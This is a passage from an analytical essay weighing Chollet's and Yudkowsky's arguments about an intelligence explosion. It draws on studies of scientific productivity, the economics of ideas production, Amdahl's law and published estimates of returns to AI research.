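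Among people from the same country, each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. If the percentages compound, someone who solved one more problem as a teenager would have about 20% more publications and 36% more citations. The result doesn't reflect talent alone, because a high score may also get a student into a better university. It is still striking that a few hours of work at eighteen predict anything about a research career, especially in such a select group.

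The same paper also has evidence for Chollet's suspicion that many potential Einsteins never get the opportunity to do important work. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% less than those from high-income countries with the same scores, and received 56% fewer citations. The two findings are compatible because ability makes more difference when people have the opportunity to use it.

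### When scientists die or lose their jobs

These studies show how much gifted people produce, but not how much science would lose without them, since others might do the same work. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang identified 112 eminent American life scientists who had died unexpectedly in mid-career, and compared these scientists' collaborators with similar researchers whose eminent collaborator was still alive.

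The collaborators' output, adjusted for the quality of the journals, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. For a star with fifty collaborators, this is like losing two and a half to four of them in addition to the star. The drop was largest for collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's, and working in the same place mattered less. This suggests that they had lost a source of ideas, not just help getting grants.

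In a later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin used a different set of deaths, those of 452 stars, to study the effect on whole fields. After a death, collaborators published much less in the star's field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Within about five years, these outsiders had made up for the loss, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

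This example strongly supports Chollet's view of a system that replaces its parts. But the newcomers were able scientists who had been working on something else, so their old fields presumably lost what the star's field gained. Some had probably stayed away because the star and the star's friends controlled which questions counted as good. Even in this case, one person had a large effect on what others worked on, though not a beneficial one.

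The Nazi government removed far more scientists at once. From April 1933 it dismissed academics who were Jewish or politically unwelcome, including nearly a fifth of Germany's mathematics professors. Some departments lost most of their best people and others lost nobody, depending on whom they had happened to hire. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences between departments to estimate what the dismissed scientists had contributed.

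| What Waldinger measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Mathematics doctoral students | Better professors (by one standard deviation) raised the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points |
| Colleagues who stayed | No detectable effect on their publications, even after a department lost very eminent people |
| Whole science departments, after losing 10% of their scientists | Output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted for decades |
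| Whole science departments, after bombing destroyed 10% of their buildings | Output fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and then recovered |

The last two rows, from *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), come unusually close to the comparison needed to test Chollet's first premise. Losing people did about four times as much damage as losing a similar share of the buildings, and the damage lasted longer, partly because strong departments attract strong recruits. But the buildings held only part of the external system. After an air raid, German scientists still had their training, their journals and the rest of the world's mathematics, and a test that removed those would probably have had a very different result.

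The departments suffered so much because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and, over the years, appointed weaker replacements. The remaining colleagues still published as much as before, which fits the finding by Azoulay and his co-authors that scientists get ideas from people in the same specialty, who often work elsewhere.

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) estimated that American patenting rose by 31% in the research fields of German Jewish émigré chemists. So Germany's loss was much larger than the world's. For science as a whole, the figures mainly show that discoveries moved with the scientists, provided there were laboratories where they went.

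### Simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, somebody will put them together. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. If there is usually a second discoverer, progress doesn't seem to depend on any particular mind.

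The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied in 1979 that chance would produce many such cases even if no discovery were inevitable. Suppose each of many people has a small, independent chance of making a certain discovery. The number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events that depends only on the average. With an average of 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery, nobody makes 45% of the discoveries, one person makes 36%, and two or more people make the remaining 19%. Simonton compared these proportions with a list of 579 multiple discoveries.

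| Number of discoverers | Expected by chance | Simonton's list |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 435 | 449 |
| Three | 116 | 104 |
| Four or more | 27 | 26 |

The match is very good. If discoveries were close to inevitable, the average number of discoverers would be much higher. With an average of five, fewer than 1% of discoveries would go unmade and only about 3% would have a single discoverer, while discoveries with four, five or six would be common.

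The match is still weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can list the discoveries that people failed to make. Merton thought that discoveries credited to one person were often being pursued by others, who stopped when they read that somebody else had finished. Whether two discoveries are the same is also debatable, and some of the "simultaneous" ones are decades apart. So although Simonton showed that a long list of multiple discoveries doesn't prove that discoveries are inevitable, he didn't prove that they depend on luck.

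His model also gives a rough idea of what better minds would add. If everybody became twice as likely to make each discovery, the average number of people making each possible discovery would rise from 0.8 to 1.6, and the share of possible discoveries that somebody makes would rise from 55% to 80%. Much of the extra ability would go into duplicate discoveries. Doubling the number of people would have the same effect in this model.

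Merton still thought talented people mattered. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with 30 other scientists in all. Others could have replaced Kelvin, but it would have taken many of them. On Merton's view, a genius does the work of many good scientists, and this can be true even if every one of the discoveries would have happened anyway.

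"Anyway" can also mean much later. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone understood their importance until other botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. In this case, the second discovery came 34 years after the first. (The world had Mendel's paper all that time, so his example also shows how little one mind can do when nobody is ready to listen.)

When a discovery has two potential discoverers, removing one of them delays it once, but making all scientists better could speed up progress permanently. Suppose each discovery depends on the one before, and better scientists need 20% less time for each. A hundred years' worth of discoveries then takes eighty years, and so does the next hundred years' worth, even if a colleague could replace any one of the scientists. Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence against crediting history to a few heroes,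 but it doesn't show whether the general level of ability matters.

### Minds outside the human range

Chollet's inference fails on its own terms, since very able people do achieve more than slightly less able ones, at least in mathematics and science. But this doesn't show how much a mind far outside the human range would achieve. Suppose we could measure ability on a scale where a typical scientist has 1 and the best scientist has 2, and that the best one produces 1.5 times as much. Here are two rules that fit:

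- Output is 3a/(a + 2), where a is ability. This levels off at 3.
- Output is a raised to the power 0.585. This never levels off.

At an ability of 1.5, the first rule gives 1.29 and the second 1.27, which no study of real scientists could tell apart. At an ability of 100, they give 2.9 and 14.8. Someone who favours the first rule expects a vastly better mind to do about the work of three scientists, and has no more evidence than someone who expects fifteen. (Go is one domain where a program has gone far beyond the best human players, but a board game needs no experiments.)

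The people in these studies are also alike in ways that a different kind of mind might not be. They all need about two decades of education, think at similar speeds, and lose what they know when they die. The studies don't measure what happens when those things change. Chollet noted that people with very high IQs seem more prone to some mental illnesses, which might mean that minds can't get much better without breaking down. Yudkowsky answered that any biological system becomes less reliable outside the conditions it evolved for. The limit may therefore be specific to human brains.

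Evidence from gifted people could just as easily lead someone to overestimate what better minds would achieve. Tenured jobs and space in leading journals are limited, so part of a gifted person's success comes from taking a place that someone else would have had. If every applicant became twice as able, the top universities would still have the same number of professorships and laboratories.

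## What limits the effect of better researchers

More capable scientists would compete for the same professorships and laboratories, and they would also use up the easier discoveries sooner. Economists who study long-run growth have an equation for the second effect, which gives the strongest formal version of the claim that better minds would not change how civilization progresses.

### The ideas equation

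The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. With S for research effort, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.
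- S is research effort, the number of researchers multiplied by how effective each one is.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once technology has doubled, and if β is 3, it produces an eighth as much.
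- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. Then S^λ grows at λ × n, which pushes the growth rate of technology up. Meanwhile A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology, which pushes it down. When technology is growing slowly, the upward push wins and growth speeds up. When technology is growing fast, ideas get harder more quickly than effort increases, and growth slows. It settles at the rate g where the two cancel, so β × g = λ × n, and:

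long-run growth rate = λn/β

This result doesn't depend on how effective researchers are. A world of geniuses would have the same long-run growth rate as a world of ordinary scientists if their research workforces grew equally fast, although the geniuses would have better technology at any given time.

The equation could also explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points out that it would be an incredible coincidence if all the wars, tariffs and policies in history had combined to produce a constant growth rate. In the equation, growth returns to λn/β after any single shock, including a sudden improvement in researchers' minds.

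### Doubling every researcher's effectiveness

Doubling everyone's effectiveness doubles S once and leaves n unchanged. Technology's growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ. The faster progress makes the remaining ideas harder to find, so growth gradually falls back to its old rate. It reaches that rate when A^β has risen by the same factor as S^λ, so the final level of technology is 2^(λ/β) times what it would have been without the doubling.

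*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of β for the whole economy, 3.1 with λ at 1. At that value, doubling every researcher's effectiveness raises the final level of technology by a factor of only about 1.25. The table shows how that gain builds up over time if research effort grows by 4.3% a year, as it has in the United States since the 1930s.

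| Years after the doubling | Growth per year | Technology | Technology without the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 127 | 115 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 153 | 132 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 211 | 174 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 500 | 400 |

This speed-up is temporary. Half of the extra growth is gone after about nine years, and the rest fades over decades. In the end the world reaches each level of technology about 16 years early, because research effort growing at 4.3% a year would have doubled in 16 years anyway.

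The result holds only if the improvement happens once. If researchers became 3% more effective every year, research effort would grow by about 7.3% a year instead of 4.3%, and long-run growth would rise permanently from 1.4% to about 2.4%. Human brains are unlikely to keep improving like that, but research effort produced by technology might grow that way.

### How much harder ideas are getting

Bloom and his colleagues got their estimate by comparing progress with the effort behind it. They define research productivity as the rate of technical progress obtained per unit of research effort. If it were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by the same percentage forever. The working-paper version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) gives these results:

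| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Research productivity fell by about 5% a year |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | Research productivity fell at a similar rate |
| Individual US firms | It fell in more than 85% of them, by about 10% a year on average |
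| The whole US economy since the 1930s | Research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold |

Economy-wide growth fell by less than half, because a 23-fold rise in research effort made up for most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), the same finding means that the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

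Research productivity falls even in economy-wide figures, which include growth from new kinds of products. Bloom and his colleagues use these figures to answer the objection that, although each technology gets harder to improve, people keep inventing new ones, as they did when they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors.

The estimate of β is much less certain than the general pattern. It is about 3.1 because research effort grew about three times as fast as TFP. Using this ratio assumes that growth was near its long-run rate and that both quantities can be measured. Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by dividing spending on "intellectual property products" by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. That spending is mostly on research and development, but it also covers music, books and films. Alexey Guzey argues in a critique of the paper that TFP is a poor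 measure of innovation and that the result for computer chips isn't robust.

Erdil and colleagues write that, in practice, often no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Hardly anyone believes research is useless, so the records are probably too short and noisy to estimate the effect precisely.

The exact value of λ matters less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives the estimate with λ at 3/4, which lowers β to 2.4 and leaves the final gain from doubling effectiveness at about 24%. But if λ is 1, technology ends up twice as advanced when β is 1, and its growth rate doubles permanently when β is 0.

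### The burden of knowledge

The easy discoveries may be running out, but Chollet also mentioned how much newcomers have to learn, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. According to Bloom and his colleagues, Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing.

How much better minds would help depends heavily on which explanation is right. If ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are gone, β describes the supply of ideas and is the same for cleverer people. But if ideas get harder to find mainly because human brains learn slowly, β partly describes the brains, so better learners would lower it and raise long-run growth. Cutting β from 3.1 to 2 in the example above would permanently raise growth from 1.4% a year to about 2.2%.

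Faster learning would also lengthen careers. Someone who studies from age 5 to 30 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research. If they learned twice as fast, they would finish studying at 17.5 and have 47.5 years, or 36% more, even if they were no better at research.

Nobody knows how much each cause contributes to the fall in research productivity, or whether these are the main causes. *Something Is Getting Harder to Find But It's Not Ideas* recommends checking other explanations before concluding anything about the nature of ideas. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky blames the slow pace of recent science on bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot". If bureaucracy is the main cause, better scientists in the same institutions might speed science up only a little. The claim that better minds leave long-run growth unchanged therefore holds only if β is high and stays the same when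 the minds change.

### Work that better minds can't speed up

The ideas equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but research combines thinking with experiments, equipment and waiting. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole. Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments. If the thinking goes 1,000 times faster, it takes about two hours, and the project takes 10.09 days instead of 100, making it about 9.9 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 10 times faster.

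In general, if a share p of the work goes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

How much better researchers would speed up progress differs greatly between fields. Cleverer doctors can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or high-energy particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

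Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same, but better minds might change them, as with multiplication on paper. They could design one experiment to settle a question for which others would have needed ten. How much this helps depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose the two are equally important at first, and thinking then increases 1,000-fold while the number of experiments stays the same.

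| How well thinking substitutes for experiments | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | About 500 times |
| Moderately well (output is the square root of thinking × experiments) | About 32 times |
| Poorly | About 2 times |
| Not at all | None |

Economists distinguish these cases by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite in the first row and 1, 1/2 and 0 in the second, third and fourth. The third row is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. When inputs substitute poorly, the scarce one soon determines the output. Chollet makes this point about bottlenecks, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a case against the singularity hypothesis makes it about AI.

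Yudkowsky replies that smart agents deliberately look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which he thinks is why the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. These workarounds take time, though, and the bottleneck slows progress in the meantime. A farmer with too little land can't do much about it this year, but over centuries people have bred better crops and made fertilizer.

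Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster in a virtual environment. They can't do new physics or biology experiments, but they can use computers, which still run at normal speed. He suggests that progress in AI might go 50 times faster rather than 1,000, partly because the researchers would have to choose smaller experiments. By comparison, he thinks giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5.

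By Amdahl's law, Yudkowsky's factor of 50 means that thinking takes up about 98% of the time. A factor of 5 from faster computers would mean that waiting for computers takes up 80%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so both factors can be right only if researchers change how they work, as Yudkowsky assumes they would. Both numbers are guesses. If waiting takes 20% of the time and the researchers can't get around it, his factor of 50 falls to 5.

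Even the lower number contradicts Chollet's premise that brains aren't a bottleneck in AI design. Much faster brains would make no difference only if thinking took up almost none of the time or experiments limited progress completely. Chollet's weaker claim, that something else becomes the bottleneck once brains improve, is consistent with the whole range from 5 to 50.

A temporary speed-up of that size could be dramatic. Suppose research in every field went 50 times faster, which is generous given how long medical trials take. With the economy-wide numbers used above, the first ten years would produce about 77 years of progress at the old rate. Growth would by then have slowed to 3.8% a year and would keep falling to its old long-run rate, leaving the world 91 years ahead of its old path. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological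 progress in less than a decade, and the ideas equation doesn't rule that out.

### Linear or exponential progress

Chollet's premise of linear progress predates his argument with Yudkowsky. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) supported it with a small simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random importance and requiring a random amount of work. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and choose the discoveries that give them the greatest total importance. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

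Chollet concludes that making an impact gets exponentially harder. His simulation shows early researchers taking the best discoveries, but the score falls by 61% and then by 21%, while an exponential decline would reduce it by the same percentage each time. He also gives the field a fixed number of discoveries, so they have to run out eventually.

Chollet builds a similar assumption into a second model, of an AI that researches AI. Each discovery makes the next one quicker, but is less valuable than the last by a constant factor. Values that shrink this way add up to a finite total, so the AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep getting smaller, and progress falls towards zero. In the ideas equation, progress with a fixed research effort slows down too, but there is no ceiling. Chollet acknowledges that his AI could improve exponentially for a while if enough big discoveries were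 available at the start.

Chollet's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* cites evidence about real science from an article Michael Nielsen worked on. Experts rated the significance of major discoveries, and the total significance per period has stayed about flat in physics, biology and medicine. These ratings are relevant, but they probably can't detect exponential growth. A physicist can say which of two discoveries mattered more, but would struggle to say whether it mattered ten times as much or a thousand.

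Yudkowsky says that a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. GDP has grown exponentially, but partly because there are more people and machines, so it doesn't measure problem-solving alone. He broadly agrees that science has progressed roughly linearly in recent history, and objects mainly to extending that claim to the past 10,000 years.

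Much of this disagreement is about units. An index that doubles every 20 years grows exponentially, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, while the number of doublings grows linearly. Bloom and his colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. They say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Chollet says that exponentially growing resources produce linear progress, and economists say that they produce steady exponential growth, but both may be describing the same history.

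Computer chips show how much the choice of measure matters. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which makes chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is not surprising that it takes many more researchers than the first. Each researcher now achieves about an eighteenth as much as in the early 1970s if we count doublings, but more than a million times as much if we count transistors added.

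Chollet wrote in 2012 that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while our knowledge of computer science was only a few times broader. A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people perceive proportional changes, so exponential improvements in computers feel like linear improvements in usefulness. But usefulness can also jump, as when a computer that needed a week to forecast tomorrow's weather becomes fast enough to do it in an hour.

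Over a long enough period, progress isn't linear even when measured in doublings, because the doublings have come faster. World output grew by well under 1% a year for most of history and by around 3% in recent decades. In Boaz's view, scientific progress has been accelerating because people use its results to make further progress. Chollet's claim is a better fit for the past century in rich countries, when growth was steady and research effort rose enormously. We can't tell from either period what would happen if research effort suddenly rose much faster than it ever has.

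### How fast organisations can change

An invention has little effect on most people's lives until somebody puts it to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will make AI's effects gradual. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarizes their view that there is a long causal chain between better AI and its impact on society. They think this would hold even if AI systems began improving themselves.

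In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. He also cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours on it. (The survey dates from 2024, so it shows how adoption began and not where it stands now.)

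Slow adoption could either delay the effect of faster invention or limit it. If organisations always take 20 years to adopt an invention, however many there are, then doubling the pace of invention will also double the pace at which the technology in use improves, 20 years later. But if organisations can absorb only a certain amount of change each year, faster invention only adds to the backlog of inventions waiting to be adopted. Electrification is good evidence of delay, but weaker evidence of a fixed limit on how much change people can absorb.

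Some institutions have a nearly fixed limit on how fast they can act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. The agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance, and cleverer vaccine researchers can't change that requirement.

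Narayanan also thinks that slow adoption can hold back invention, because AI now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads. This argument seems right for driving, and probably for medicine and management, but it is much less convincing for mathematics or programming, where a system can often check its own answers before anyone uses it.

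*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects that gradual effects at first don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. That is fair, since a technology that starts slowly may stay slow or speed up later. A more specific difficulty is that AI developers can use a new system to build the next one without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to reorganize. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits to everybody else and reduce the revenue that pays for research, but it wouldn't directly stop the developers from getting further ahead.

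## What changes when researchers can be manufactured

In the ideas equation, doubling every researcher's effectiveness once speeds up progress only temporarily. This assumes that better technology doesn't produce more researchers, which is roughly true when the researchers are people. A university that wants another chemist has to find someone who has spent about 25 years growing up and training. A company with an AI system that could do research would only need another computer to run another copy. If its engineers then halved the computing power the system needs, the company's existing chips could run twice as many copies.

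Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the stock of chips stays the same. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. Research effort, S, is then a constant c times A, and the ideas equation becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × (cA)^λ × A^(−β) = θc^λ × A^(λ − β)

Improving the software now adds researchers, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for this, and growth keeps accelerating. If λ equals β, growth stays steady, and if λ is smaller, it slows.

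With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. With β at 1.5, each doubling divides the growth rate by 1.41, so the next takes 1.41 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| Time taken by | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
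| 5th doubling | 3 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 10th doubling | 16 days | 1 year | 23 years |
| 20th doubling | 12 hours | 1 year | 724 years |
| All 20 doublings | 3.4 years | 20 years | about 2,470 years |

Manufacturing researchers helps even when β is 1.5. Each doubling then takes 1.41 times as long as the last, compared with 2.83 times if the number of researchers were fixed. Technology can therefore produce its own researchers without causing an explosion.

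### Why the acceleration has to stop

With β at 0.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years. No real process can do that, so something missing from the equation must slow progress first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several possible limits. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible design, and there may be too little training data for some skills.

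Ord thinks a limit on speed is particularly likely. The equation treats progress as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design and train a new AI system before it can help with its successor, which takes what Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. A company that needed a month to train each new system would soon fall behind a schedule of one doubling every 12 hours.

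An older model shows how much depends on shortening the generation time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers working on faster computers. If computer speeds double after two years, the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after that, and so on, so all the doublings happen within four years. But faster thinking does little to shorten the time it takes to build chip factories.

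Ord suggests a more realistic sequence. As AI takes over from people, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, then eventually levels off as the technology approaches a ceiling. The gains before then could still be large, since ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start.

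### When technology produced more people

The size of the human population used to depend on technology in a similar way. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer modelled a world in which better technology lets the land feed more people, who then invent more technology. As Ord summarizes the paper, Kremer found that population growth had sped up over the past million years, and that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In that pattern, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

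World population reached 1 billion in about 1804, 2 billion in 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, so the three doublings took about 123, 47 and 48 years. Growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year. Birth rates then fell in most of the world as people got richer, so better technology no longer led to ever faster population growth.

Kremer also compared regions that lost contact when seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which started with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. This fits his model, but a comparison of so few regions can't rule out other explanations, such as better crops and animals in the Old World. Estimates of ancient populations are largely guesswork, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

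If Kremer is even roughly right, technology increased the number of minds for thousands of years, and growth accelerated. Chollet's evidence of linear progress comes from the twentieth century, when birth rates had already fallen in many of the countries that did most of the research. We can't infer much from that evidence about what happens when technology produces researchers again, especially if a new one takes minutes to start up rather than decades to raise.

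The history also gives some support to Chollet's argument that "antagonistic processes" arise in response to self-improvement and stop it. The fall in birth rates is a good example, because it ended the acceleration without ideas having to run out. Birth rates don't limit the number of AI systems, but people might stop paying for more chips, or governments might restrict them.

### Whether civilization already improves itself

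Chollet's argument that self-improvement is nothing new draws on the track record of other systems as well as civilization. In the passages that MIRI reprinted, he says that most systems improve themselves, and the ones he lists, like civilization, haven't exploded. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has a larger army with which to expand, and people with more money can make more by investing it.

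Yudkowsky agrees that the world is full of self-improvement if the term covers any process with a positive feedback loop, but replies that some loops, such as the cascade of neutrons in a nuclear weapon, run much faster than others. He calls Chollet's mistake "precedented, therefore harmless" and compares it to arguing that society could handle a supernova because it already handles thermonuclear weapons.

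Feedback loops differ in strength as well as speed, so we can't predict what one will do just from knowing that it exists. Savings that earn 2% a year take 35 years to double. In a nuclear bomb, each splitting atom can cause about two more to split within roughly ten nanoseconds. Eighty doublings take less than a microsecond, enough to split about as many atoms as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. In a power reactor running steadily, each splitting atom causes one more to split on average, and if the average falls below one, the reaction dies out.

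That is a good answer to Chollet, but it counts equally against Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion might not follow, because ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short. The paper distinguishes feedback loops, which most technologies have, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any more human researchers or chips. The comparison with neutrons shows that such an acceleration is possible in principle, but whether AI research would behave like a bomb, a reactor or a savings account depends on how strong the feedback is.

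### Estimates for AI software

The most important number is λ/β, often called the returns to research. It is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates for AI software, which are shown in the table below. The last row is the economy-wide estimate by Bloom and his colleagues, and the last column assumes that λ is 1 and research effort is proportional to A.

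| Kind of technology | Returns to research | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Whole US economy | 0.32 | Not given | 4.3 |

An explosion looks much more likely in AI software than in technology in general, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates may also be too high. The computing power AI researchers had for experiments grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to the researchers may be due to that growth.

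Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. Treating it that way implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all necessary, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks.

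In this model, an explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures efficiency by combining several estimates of how quickly the computing power AI needs for the same job falls. On average, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. That puts the returns for efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

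Tadepalli measures capability with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR calculates each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. If real AI research has a similar mix of tasks, the returns for capability come to 3.45, well above the threshold.

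Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and the estimates he uses range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

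The model has two limitations that could matter a lot. It includes AI that is better than any human at choosing what to investigate only as a gain in efficiency on that task, which probably makes an explosion look less likely than it is. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is.

### Whether experiments hold AI researchers back

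A fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers as software improves, but it can't necessarily run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what acceleration then requires. If extra thinking can replace experiments fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), λ must still exceed β. If it can't (an elasticity below 1), β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

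One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers uses records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher, and they did. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which is high enough to allow an explosion.

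But companies may have bought more computing power because larger AI models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its latest models, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

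The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later figure, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. The ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

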